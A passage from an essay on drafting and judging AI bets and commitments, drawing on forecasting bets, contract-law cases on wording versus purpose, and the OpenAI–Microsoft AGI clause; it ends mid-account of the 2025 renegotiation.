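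Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that contest under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to a second condition, that the AI could solve the contest's hardest problem.

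In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so they met the gold condition but not the condition on the hardest problem. Each condition could be settled clearly from the written terms, but anyone who remembered the bet as being about "AI mastering the Olympiad" could not have said who won.

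The two men had also avoided a problem in the rules of an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected that such a rule could make a forecast count as false even if the ability existed, and based his own forecast on the ability alone. Neither winning system was public in July 2025, so their scores wouldn't have counted under the Grand Challenge's rules.

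The second condition was harder to draft. Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but he chose a fixed procedure so that nobody could dispute the choice later. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

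In 2024 this procedure wrongly picked problem 3 as the hardest, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Problem 6 was actually the hardest that year, and only five contestants solved it. Google DeepMind's AI solved problem 6 but failed problem 3, so it did not meet the terms even though it had solved the hardest problem. The error did not affect the outcome, because the system had taken up to three days on some problems, far over the time limit. With a looser limit, Christiano would have avoided a missed forecast only because the procedure picked the wrong problem. The number of contestants who solved each problem, which the organisers publish after every contest, would have been a better measure of difficulty and just as mechanical.

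The two had staked no money, only some credibility as forecasters. Christiano had given an AI gold a probability of 8% and his opponent had given it 16%, so the result favoured his opponent by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. Either way, a single contest is fairly weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth.

### A judge appointed in advance

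In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated instructions. DALL-E 2, the best-known generator at the time, captured the mood of a request but mixed up the details. If someone asked for a red ball on a blue cube, it might draw a blue ball. Vitor thought this showed a basic lack of understanding that larger models wouldn't fix.

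Alexander and his opponent agreed on five image requests, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each request. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the requests, at least one picture was correct in every detail. If they disagreed about the result, Gwern, the writer who had reviewed Long Bets, would decide.

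Three months later Alexander got some pictures from Google's Imagen and announced on his blog that he had won. Readers objected that details were still wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked its professional annotators to judge the pictures, and they agreed with the readers. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait the full three years. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), by Alexander, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw the scenes by mid-2025 and that Gwern ruled that Alexander had won.

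A judge was the right choice here because no instrument could have measured whether a picture was correct in every detail, and Gwern only had to check the pictures against a short list. The trouble in 2022 arose because one bettor judged his own win. A sentence requiring Gwern's agreement to any early claim of victory would have prevented it.

The terms were easier to meet than the bettors' argument suggests. Suppose a model draws each of the five scenes correctly one time in ten. Its chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of doing so for at least three of the five scenes is about 77%. Alexander would probably have won with a model that got nine pictures out of ten wrong, which few people would describe as following instructions well. The models of 2025 were much better than that, so the loose threshold didn't decide the bet, though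 it could have a year or two earlier. A stricter requirement, such as eight correct pictures out of ten, would have been closer to what the two were arguing about.

### When a Millennium Prize problem counts as solved

The outcome of a bet on whether AI will solve a mathematical problem can depend on how the bettors define "solve", even though a proof is either right or wrong. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Suppose two people bet on whether AI will solve one of them by the end of 2026. They could define "solve" as producing a proof that a computer has checked or as winning Clay's prize, and in 2026 these definitions give different answers.

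The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by a large team of AI agents, that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

A blow-up with a suitable outside force solves the official problem, though some readers may feel that the force spoils the result because the natural question is what a fluid does when nobody pushes it. The official problem statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that smooth solutions always exist with no outside force, one for fluid filling infinite space and the other for flow that repeats periodically. The other two say that smooth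 solutions can break down in those settings, and they explicitly allow a smooth force. Fefferman explains that this gives "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

It didn't answer the natural question of whether the equations can blow up with no outside force, though. The statements about smoothness assume no force and the statements about breakdown allow one, so they aren't opposites. In September it was still possible that fluids blow up only under an outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved that the equations can blow up without one. A bet on the official problem therefore came due in September, and a bet on the unforced question in November.

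Under Clay's rules, neither proof can win the prize for years. A solution must first appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a respected refereed journal. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the proof. The institute's scientific advisory board considers an award only after that. Even if the board treated OpenAI's own release as publication, which is unlikely, the wait would last until September 2028. Clay has awarded only one prize so far. It announced that award in 2010, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman had posted online in 2002 and 2003.

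Clay also has to decide who deserves the money, and credit for the September proof is in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute could delay an award, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

A bet on AI's abilities should therefore use the computer-checked proof as its criterion. Clay's rules suit a prize, where a mistaken award would be embarrassing and a few years' delay does little harm, but a bet that ends in 2026 would close before a proof could qualify under them.

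The computer confirms that the proof establishes a statement written in a formal language, but people still have to judge whether that statement means the same as Fefferman's English one. If a translator left out the condition that the force must be smooth, for example, the computer would accept a proof of a much easier theorem. Bettors can deal with this by agreeing on the formal statement when they sign, or by naming a mathematician to compare the two texts, which takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

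### A small and selective record

Gwern calculated how confident a donor must be of winning for a bet on Long Bets to raise more money for charity than investing the stake and donating it later. Assuming the stake earns 3% a year on Long Bets and 7% in the stock market, the chance of winning a bet that lasts t years must exceed ½ × (1.07/1.03)ᵗ. That is 54% for a two-year bet and 73% for a ten-year one. Beyond about 18 years, investing raises more even if the donor is certain to win.

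Kapor and Kurzweil's bet lasts 27 years. On Gwern's assumptions, a winner who staked $10,000 would send about $44,000 to charity, compared with $62,000 if they had invested the stake in the stock market instead. People who accept such terms mostly want to defend an idea in public and have reputations to protect, so they are unusually likely to word the bet carefully, concede when they lose, and accept a ruling they dislike.

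Although its bets are made at even odds, Long Bets doesn't attract especially accurate forecasters. Gwern counted more than three times as many false predictions as true ones among those that had expired, most of which nobody had bet against.

The AI bets are no more representative. People remember the Olympiad and image bets because well-known writers made them and reported the results, while a badly worded bet that two strangers fell out over would have gone unrecorded. The amounts were also small. Alexander risked only some embarrassment and, at most, $100 by withdrawing a premature claim. The losing side was much less gracious when $242 million in trades depended on whether Zelensky's jacket was a suit.

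## How courts read a text when wording and purpose diverge

Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake are more likely to sue than public bettors are, so judges have long experience interpreting conditions whose wording and purpose diverge. Some AI commitments are contracts that a court might have to interpret. The arbiters of other commitments can use the courts' methods, even where no court would hear the case.

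### New York keeps to the text

In 1986 a property developer agreed to buy two acres on Long Island for $750,000. Someone was suing the owners over the land, so the two sides added a clause to the standard form under which "either party shall have the right to cancel" if the lawsuit hadn't ended by 1 June 1987. The lawsuit was still going on that day. The developer still wanted the land, but on 2 June the owners cancelled and returned the deposit.

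The developer had already gone to court. Its vice-president swore that the clause was only meant to protect the buyer, who had feared that the lawsuit would make it hard to borrow money for construction. The developer also alleged that the owners had done nothing to defend the lawsuit because they hoped to cancel and sell for more. The owners didn't reply to any of this and relied on the words "either party".

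In *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri* (Kaye, 1990), New York's highest court held that judges should generally enforce a clear and complete contract as written. They may not use outside evidence to change its meaning or to make a clear text look ambiguous. Lawyers call this the plain-meaning rule, or the four-corners rule, because the judge looks only at what is on the page.

Judge Judith Kaye defended the rule on the grounds that witnesses lie, forget and die, and that juries may misjudge what they hear. She also thought the clause made sense as written. The owners were lending the buyer two-thirds of the price, so they might well have wanted a way out. The neighbouring clauses gave rights to the buyer alone, so the parties evidently knew how to write a one-sided right.

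Kaye's practical reasons are stronger for a promise that comes due in 2045, when the people who made it may be dead or may remember only what suits them. But the rule can also give someone a right that neither side intended. A lower appeal court had accepted the developer's undisputed account and ordered the owners to sell.

### California looks at the context

In the leading case for the opposite approach, the contractor Thomas Drayage agreed to replace the metal cover of a steam turbine for Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, and to compensate it for any injury to property connected with the work. The cover fell and damaged the turbine, which cost about $25,000 to repair. The contractor argued that the compensation clause covered only other people's property. It offered evidence of what the utility's staff had said and of how the two companies had treated similar contracts.

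The trial judge agreed that this was the classic wording for a clause about other people's property, but he thought the plain language also covered the utility's turbine, and he refused to hear the evidence. California's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968. Chief Justice Roger Traynor held that a judge must provisionally consider such evidence, and must admit it if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. He argued that words have no fixed meaning apart from the people who use them, so a judge who calls a text plain may only be describing how it reads to a judge.

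Traynor's argument applies well to AI commitments because their terms are often technical and new. Anthropic presumably thought its threshold about compressing two years of progress into one was clear until readers found two meanings in it.

The usual objection to Traynor's test is that it leaves no wording safe. In 1988 Alex Kozinski, a federal judge, had to apply it to a $56.5 million loan at 12.25% interest. The borrower, a partnership that included two large law firms, had agreed not to repay the loan in the first 12 years. When interest rates fell, the borrower claimed it could repay at once for a 10% fee. Kozinski thought the contract clearly ruled this out, but he held that California law entitled the borrower to offer its evidence, and he complained at length about the uncertainty this would cause.

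The two approaches differ mainly over who gets a hearing, and less over who should win. In California, the Long Island developer could have given its account, but would still have had to show that "either party" can reasonably mean "the buyer". It would probably have lost there too, after a longer and more expensive case.

American courts that favour context often rely on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, professors and practising lawyers. It isn't binding, but five of its sections serve as a short guide to interpreting a commitment.

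| Section | Rule |
|---|---|
| 201 | If both sides gave a term the same meaning, that meaning counts. If they differed, one side's meaning prevails if the other side knew of it, or should have, and the reverse isn't true |
| 202 | Read words in the light of all the circumstances, and give great weight to the parties' principal purpose if it can be established |
| 203 | Prefer a reasonable and lawful reading. Specific terms outweigh general ones, and negotiated terms outweigh standard ones |
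| 204 | If the parties left out a term they need, the court supplies a reasonable one |
| 205 | Each side must act in good faith when carrying out and enforcing the contract |

Suppose two people bet on "AGI by 2035". If both meant software that can do most office work, section 201 applies that meaning, even if the dictionary definition differs. If one also required robots and neither had any reason to know of the difference, neither is bound by the other's meaning. There may then be no agreement, in which case an arbiter would return the stakes.

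Section 202 is harder to apply to a bet than to a business deal. The two sides of a bet want opposite results, and their shared purpose is to find out who was right about some larger question. Unless they write that question down, each will later describe it in whatever way helps them win.

### The English courts move towards context

English judges once kept close to the text, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, moved decisively towards context in *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (Goff, Lloyd and Hoffmann, 1997). Investors who had received bad financial advice had signed their legal claims over to a compensation scheme. The form let them keep "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against the building society that had lent them money. Rescission means cancelling a contract. Read literally, "any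 claim" would have left the scheme with nothing to sue the society for.

Lord Hoffmann, with the majority, read the form as if the bracket were in a different place, so that investors kept only claims for rescission, whether for undue influence or another reason. He asked what the document would have meant to a reasonable reader who knew everything the parties could have known when they signed. The background could include almost anything except the negotiations and each side's private intentions. If it showed that something had gone wrong with the language, judges didn't have to pretend that the parties meant what they had written. Lord Lloyd dissented because he thought the words couldn't have that meaning.

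*Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank* (2011) concerned a bank's promise to refund the instalments that buyers had paid for ships under construction. On one reading, the promise didn't apply if the shipbuilder became insolvent, which was when the buyers would need it most. The UK Supreme Court held that if a text has two possible meanings, a judge may choose the one that fits business common sense.

### A £90 charge that grows to £1 million

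Four years later, the same court had to decide how far common sense could influence the reading of a contract. Oxwich Leisure Park in South Wales has 91 holiday chalets on 99-year leases that all run from December 1974. Each tenant pays a yearly service charge towards services such as road maintenance, mowing and refuse collection. In most of the leases, the charge starts at £90 and rises by 10% every three years. In 1980, after years of high inflation, the landlords began granting leases in which the charge rises by 10% every year, and 25 chalets ended up with that term.

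Under the yearly version, the charge n years after 1974 is £90 × 1.1ⁿ. The last column shows £90 adjusted for inflation.

| Year | 10% every three years | 10% every year | £90 adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | £90 | £90 | £90 |
| 1980 | £109 | £159 | £219 |
| 1988 | £132 | £342 | £350 |
| 2000 | £193 | £1,073 | £557 |
| 2012 | £282 | £3,366 | £794 |
| 2072 | £1,900 | £1,025,004 | unknown |

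The fixed 10% was a proxy for inflation, and by 1988 it had produced almost the right figure. After that, inflation stayed low while the charge kept compounding at 10%.

The judgment gives two figures for the charge in the final year. Lord Neuberger (2015), in *Arnold v Britton and others*, put it at over £550,000 by 2072 because he counted from 1980, when the lease he used was granted (£90 × 1.1⁹² is about £579,000). Lord Carnwath, who dissented, counted from 1974 and got £1,025,004, or £90 × 1.1⁹⁸. Carnwath's figure follows the wording, because the clause sets £90 for the first year of the term and every term began in 1974. His table has a smaller error. The three-yearly column lists £145, £212 and £311 for 1988, 2000 and 2012, which is one increase too many each time, although his text uses the correct £132 for 1988 and £282 for 2012.

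The tenants asked the court to read "up to" into the clause before "£90", so that each would pay a fair share of the real costs, with the rising figure as a maximum. The court refused by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger reasoned that the words are the best guide to what the parties agreed, because the parties control the words of their contract but not the circumstances around it. He said judges should apply common sense as of the day of signing, however badly the deal turns out, and shouldn't rescue people from imprudent bargains. Lord Hodge agreed, and added that a court can correct a mistake only if it is sure both that there was one and what the correction should be.

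The majority also answered the objection that its reading was absurd. Inflation had exceeded 10% for much of the 1970s, and the judges thought the clause could be viewed as a gamble for both sides, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants) [2015] UKSC 36* (2015). If inflation had stayed at 15%, the landlord would have been the one asking for help.

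Carnwath started from the opening words of the clause, under which the tenant pays "a proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses. A fixed sum set without regard to those expenses can't stay proportionate. If running the park cost £72,000 in 2012 and costs rise by 3% a year, then from about 2059 a single tenant on the yearly version would pay more than the whole park costs to run. Carnwath calculated that such a tenant would owe £11.2 million between the end of 2013 and 2072, while a neighbour on the three-yearly version would owe £53,386. He found it inconceivable that someone buying a modest holiday chalet would have risked so much on a 90-year inflation forecast that no economist would attempt. Only the clearest words could justify that result, and he didn't think these were clear enough.

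Carnwath's account of what the tenants wanted is much more convincing, and Neuberger conceded that the dissent led to "a much more satisfactory outcome in common sense terms". The majority's approach is easier to predict, because anyone with the lease and a calculator could have worked out the result in 1980. The landlord said she was willing to renegotiate and link the charge to consumer prices. The original drafters could have made that link by naming an official price index.

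In *Wood v Capita* (2017), the court denied that the chalet case was a retreat from *Rainy Sky*, which is how many lawyers had seen it. Simmons & Simmons' *Contractual interpretation* reports that Hodge wrote that the two cases "were saying the same thing". Judges should use both text and context, and the weight of each depends on the nature, formality and quality of the drafting. A long agreement between professional advisers gets a closer reading than a short informal one. On that approach, an arbiter has much more room to consider context when reading a bet two people made in a few social media posts than when reading a 30-page safety policy.

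Capita had bought an insurance business whose sellers promised to cover losses from customers' complaints. The firm's own employees, rather than customers, revealed the problem, so the court held that the promise didn't apply. According to *Wood v Capita Insurance Services Ltd*, a case summary, Capita might have had a claim under another part of the contract but appears to have missed a two-year deadline, and the judges declined to give it better terms than it had agreed to.

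Soon afterwards Lord Sumption, who had sat in both cases, gave a lecture mocking judges' fondness for speculating about why businesspeople write what they do. Newington-Bridges (2017), in *Wood v Capita Insurance Services [2017] UKSC 24*, quotes him calling such speculation "a luxurious occupation". A judge in 2040 who tries to reconstruct what an AI company feared in 2026 will also be speculating.

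### When circumstances change

Sometimes the wording is clear, but events have left it with no purpose to serve. In 1902 Henry agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of Krell's rooms in Pall Mall on two days in June, when King Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass the windows. The written agreement didn't mention the coronation. The King fell ill, the processions didn't take place on those days, and Krell sued for the unpaid £50. The Court of Appeal excused Henry under what lawyers call frustration of the contract, because both men had treated the processions as the foundation of the deal.

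Courts rarely release a party from a contract because its purpose has failed. In a case from the summer of 1902, a man had hired a steamboat to watch the King's naval review and tour the fleet. The review was cancelled, but the fleet was still there, so he had to pay. Extra cost isn't enough to release a party, and a foreseeable risk usually isn't either. In 2019 an English court held that Brexit didn't release the European Medicines Agency from a 25-year lease in London, even though the agency had to move to an EU country.

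Frustration also ends a contract instead of repairing it. That would be tolerable for a bet on a benchmark that no longer exists, because the bettors could take their money back. But if a company has promised to stop training at a certain score, ending the promise leaves it free to keep training. American courts are no more willing to repair contracts, as the case of the airline and the oil company showed when their price listing stopped tracking the market.

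A court can instead add a term that the parties left out. English judges do this only if the contract wouldn't work without the term or the term is too obvious to need stating, and the term can't contradict the text. The chalet tenants also claimed an implied promise that they wouldn't have to pay more than their neighbours, but lost because the lease expressly set the yearly increase.

Aberdeen City Council won such a case in 2011. It had sold land on terms that gave it a share of the proceeds if the buyer resold it. The buyer then sold the land to a sister company for less than it was worth. The Supreme Court based the council's share on the market value instead of the actual price, because the contract used market value for two other ways of disposing of the land. The judges could see from the contract itself what the parties would have wanted. An AI commitment that gives a few worked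 examples of what should count, and why, helps a later judge in the same way.

### A milestone tied to one kind of approval

In 2019 the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash plus up to $2.35 billion tied to ten milestones. Two milestones depended on sales and eight on clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The largest of the eight, worth $400 million, required "510(k) premarket notification" for the use of a robot called iPlatform in two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021.

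The 510(k) route is a relatively quick route for devices that resemble something already on the market. Six months after the parties signed, the FDA told them that new surgical robots like iPlatform would no longer qualify and would need the De Novo route, which is for novel devices. J&J's own staff expected this to add about 60 days, and Auris had left five months of slack in the schedule. J&J nevertheless cut the value of the milestones in its accounts to zero, which produced a gain of about $984 million. It shelved the robot in 2021 and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

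Fortis Advisors, acting for Auris's former shareholders, sued in Delaware and won more than $1 billion in 2024. The trial judge, Lori Will, relied partly on a duty of good faith that Delaware law reads into every contract. Both sides had assumed that the 510(k) route would be open, and the contract didn't provide for its closure. Will therefore held that J&J should have sought De Novo clearance and treated it as equivalent. To calculate damages, she multiplied each missed payment by the chance of success that the parties had assumed when they signed:

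0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $900 million.

The rest was for fraud over a separate milestone, plus interest.

On 12 January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously struck out the $300 million for the first milestone. Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson and Ethicon, Inc. v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, explained that good faith can fill a gap only where the parties couldn't have anticipated what happened. The FDA had warned Auris months before the signing that the 510(k) route might not be available. The De Novo route already existed, and the parties could have written "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway", but they chose what LeGrow called "a binary, objective trigger". It didn't matter to the court that switching from 510(k) to De Novo would have made little practical difference.

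LeGrow compared the case with an earlier one about mobile phones. A business partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the licences that existed at the time. Regulators later created a new class of licence for a rival technology, and the court refused to extend the promise to it. An AI commitment that refers to "large language models" could fail in the same way if developers switch to a different kind of system.

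J&J still lost most of the appeal because it had also promised "commercially reasonable efforts", a standard rather than a rule, defined as the effort it usually made for its own priority devices. The only comparable priority device was an orthopaedic robot called Velys. J&J had put iPlatform through a 25-day contest against a rival in-house robot, moved more than 200 of the rival's staff onto the project, insisted on a harder operation for the first application, and dropped the staff bonuses tied to the milestones. It had done none of this to Velys. Its finance chief had also pointed out that combining iPlatform with the rival robot looked better after accounting for the effect on the milestone payments.

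J&J replied that the contract let it consider ten factors, including profitability. LeGrow held that those factors let J&J choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but not abandon the milestones for other business goals. The later milestones also required 510(k) clearance, but they could still be met, because once iPlatform had De Novo clearance for one operation, it could serve as its own precedent for 510(k) applications covering others.

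On 26 January 2026, the trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis. Of this, $600 million was for the five remaining milestones and about $61 million was for the fraud. The rest is presumably interest.

The mechanical criterion failed the sellers when a regulator changed its procedures. The vaguer promise about effort still protected them, but enforcing it took a ten-day trial with 32 witnesses. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) reports one firm's advice to plan for the regulator eliminating, replacing or modifying the approval that a contract names, even if that seems unlikely.

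### When the contract names the decider

Many contracts let one party decide whether a clause applies. The clause might take effect if something has happened "in the opinion of the company", much like the "if we determine" branch of Anthropic's research threshold. Courts enforce such clauses but limit how the party may use them. In a 1948 Delaware case, an underwriter could cancel a sale if market conditions made it inadvisable in its "absolute judgment", but the court held that this judgment still had to be sincere and honest. A later Delaware decision, which LeGrow quotes, applies the same duty to a party that decides whether a condition has been met.

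The UK Supreme Court went further in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). Mr Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit of about $230,000 unless, in the company's opinion, his death resulted from his own wilful act. A BP manager accepted an internal report that suicide was the most likely explanation, and the company refused to pay his widow. The court ruled for her by three votes to two. It held that a party with the power to decide such a question under a contract must consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and come to a conclusion that a rational decision-maker could reach. Suicide is a serious and inherently unlikely explanation, so BP needed stronger evidence than it had.

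A court using the Braganza test examines how the company reached its opinion, not whether the opinion was right. Under a contract worded like Anthropic's threshold, a staff survey like the one METR criticised would be awkward to defend, even if the company's conclusion was correct.

Courts interfere much less with an independent expert's decision. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the sellers of a company were due an extra payment that depended on its sales. The two sides' accountants couldn't agree on which sales counted, so a third firm decided as an expert, whose decision was final and binding under the contract. It gave a figure without reasons. The sellers argued that it must have made a mistake, but the English Court of Appeal refused to consider whether it had. An expert's mistake doesn't invalidate the decision if the expert did what the contract required. A court would intervene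 if the expert had done something else, such as valuing shares in the wrong company, or if there had been fraud.

This near-finality makes an expert attractive for AI commitments, because the losing side can't reopen a technical argument in front of a judge who knows less about it. It also makes the instructions very important, because if the parties ask an expert whether "a model has reached AGI", even a strange answer will probably stand. The same would be true of a contract that left the meaning of AGI to a panel, a choice that OpenAI and Microsoft eventually had to consider.

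If a contract's decision-maker is missing, a court can sometimes decide instead. In *Sudbrook v Eggleton* (House of Lords, 1982), tenants had the right to buy their premises at a price set by two valuers, one appointed by each side. The landlord refused to appoint one. The judges held that the valuers were only a means of reaching a fair price, so the court could set the price itself. They might have decided otherwise if the contract had named a particular person whose own judgment mattered. Parties who choose a famous AI researcher as their referee should therefore specify whether they want that person's opinion or would accept any competent referee's.

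### What carries over to other commitments

Many American states still refuse to enforce private wagers, though Great Britain made gambling contracts enforceable in 2007. Even where a bet is unenforceable, an arbiter can follow the courts' methods, but has good reason to depart from one of them. English judges ignore the parties' negotiations partly because a contract can pass to people who never saw them, like the later owners of the chalets. Two bettors who worked out their terms in a public thread have no such successors to protect, so the thread is some of the best evidence of what they meant.

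A company's voluntary safety policy usually isn't a contract with the public, because nobody outside the company has given anything in return for it and the company normally keeps the right to change it. Outsiders therefore can't rely on the duty of good faith or on the Braganza test. They may have a claim if the company repeats the promise in a contract with a customer or investor, or if the policy misleads people in breach of consumer or securities law. In a claim under those laws, a court would mainly ask whether the company's statements were deceptive rather than whether its model had crossed a threshold.

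The company can still choose to adopt the courts' standards. It could promise to record the evidence for and against each decision, or sign a contract that gives an independent body the right to sue. The case for keeping to the wording is also stronger for a policy than for a bet, because the public can read the policy but can't see what the company had in mind.

Judges interpret statutes with similar tools, reading the words in context and giving some weight to purpose. But hundreds of legislators may have voted for the same sentence for different reasons, so judges have less shared intention to find. Judges are also wary of stretching a law that carries penalties, since people must be able to tell in advance what it forbids. A court that wouldn't read "510(k)" as "De Novo" is very unlikely to read 10²⁵ operations as 10²⁴ just because developers have become more efficient.

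The limits on discretion carry over most directly, because the judges in *Braganza* borrowed their test from the law on how officials must use their powers. A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous must consider the relevant evidence and reach a rational conclusion. The meaning of the statute is a separate question, which American federal courts have decided for themselves since 2024 instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

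Frustration has no real equivalent in legislation. A statute whose purpose has disappeared generally stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

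## How one contract tried to define AGI

From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two companies first let OpenAI's board decide, then added a profit figure, and later required a panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with calendar dates.

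### The board decides

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled, and received a licence to its technology. The licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also says there that its primary duty is to humanity, so it presumably wanted this limit to prevent an investor from gaining rights to such systems.

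*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, dates the Charter to April 2018, more than a year before the deal. The Charter's sentence was meant to describe a mission, and it makes a poor trigger. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could test the condition before businesses had put the systems to work, and notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. "Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose AI outperforms people in jobs that employ 45% of workers but pay 60% of all wages. It then outperforms them at most work as measured by wages, but not by number of jobs. The target also moves. If machines make bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of the economy and the work that still needs people becomes a larger one.

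Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit and found that Microsoft's finance chief expected the company to profit mainly from OpenAI's spending on its cloud service, Azure. Neither side had much reason to spend time on the wording of a clause it didn't expect to use.

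By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and OpenAI's board could still cut off its access to future models by declaring AGI. Microsoft had influence over the board, though it had no seat on it. After the board fired chief executive Sam Altman that November, Microsoft's leaders discussed possible new directors with him by text message, and one of them rejected a candidate with "Strong strong no". The messages GeekWire quotes don't mention the AGI clause, but the new directors would have the power to declare AGI.

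### A profit figure of $100 billion

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a more definite test. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The figure came from the caps OpenAI then placed on its investors' returns. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's definition, which the contract kept.

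The $100 billion threshold protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, so at that rate it would have needed 25 years to earn $100 billion even with no costs. It was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investment. If the two figures count roughly the same money, OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until its systems could earn Microsoft roughly its target return.

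Profit is a poor proxy for the Charter's definition, though. A company can make $100 billion without AGI, as Alphabet, Google's parent company, roughly did in 2024, mostly from advertising. A company can also build AGI and earn little from it, because rivals with similar systems may push prices down towards cost or because the system is too dangerous to sell. If the contract required both tests, as The Decoder's account suggests, advertising profits alone could never have ended Microsoft's rights. The remaining error favoured Microsoft, which would have kept its rights if AGI had been built but was unprofitable.

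The test was also less mechanical than it looks, because an accountant can measure what a system has earned but not what it could earn. The reported wording also sets no time period, and a system that makes $5 billion a year can generate $100 billion in 20 years. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to present optimistic forecasts, while Microsoft would have wanted audited profits, and someone would have had to choose between them. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The contract was secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the profit test limited that power.

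### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company in February 2024, before the profit figure became public. He claimed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He relied partly on a paper in which Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 an early, incomplete version of AGI.

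The argument that GPT-4 was AGI was weak. GPT-4 did well on professional exams, but it couldn't work alone for long and didn't outperform people at most jobs. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft thought it was AGI, and courts usually give a contract term the meaning both parties shared. Musk also ran a competitor, xAI, and would have gained if Microsoft had lost access to GPT-4.

Musk dropped that suit and filed another in federal court in August 2024. Only two claims were left by the time of the trial, and the main one was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that "It's not OK to steal a charity" (Axios, *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge told the jury that this wasn't "a technical case", The Information reports, and kept both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. In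 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). It deliberated for less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The trial therefore ended without a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### A panel checks the declaration

By 2025 OpenAI's executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft wanted the clause removed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. If Nadella was right, an honest judge would never have ended Microsoft's rights. Microsoft apparently feared a false declaration of AGI, and Nolan describes a reported worry that OpenAI would use one high-performing model to make the declaration prematurely.

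OpenAI's more urgent problem was replacing its capped-profit company with one that could issue ordinary shares. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing this change by the end of the year. The 2019 agreement required Microsoft's approval for the change, which put Microsoft in a strong position to renegotiate the clause.

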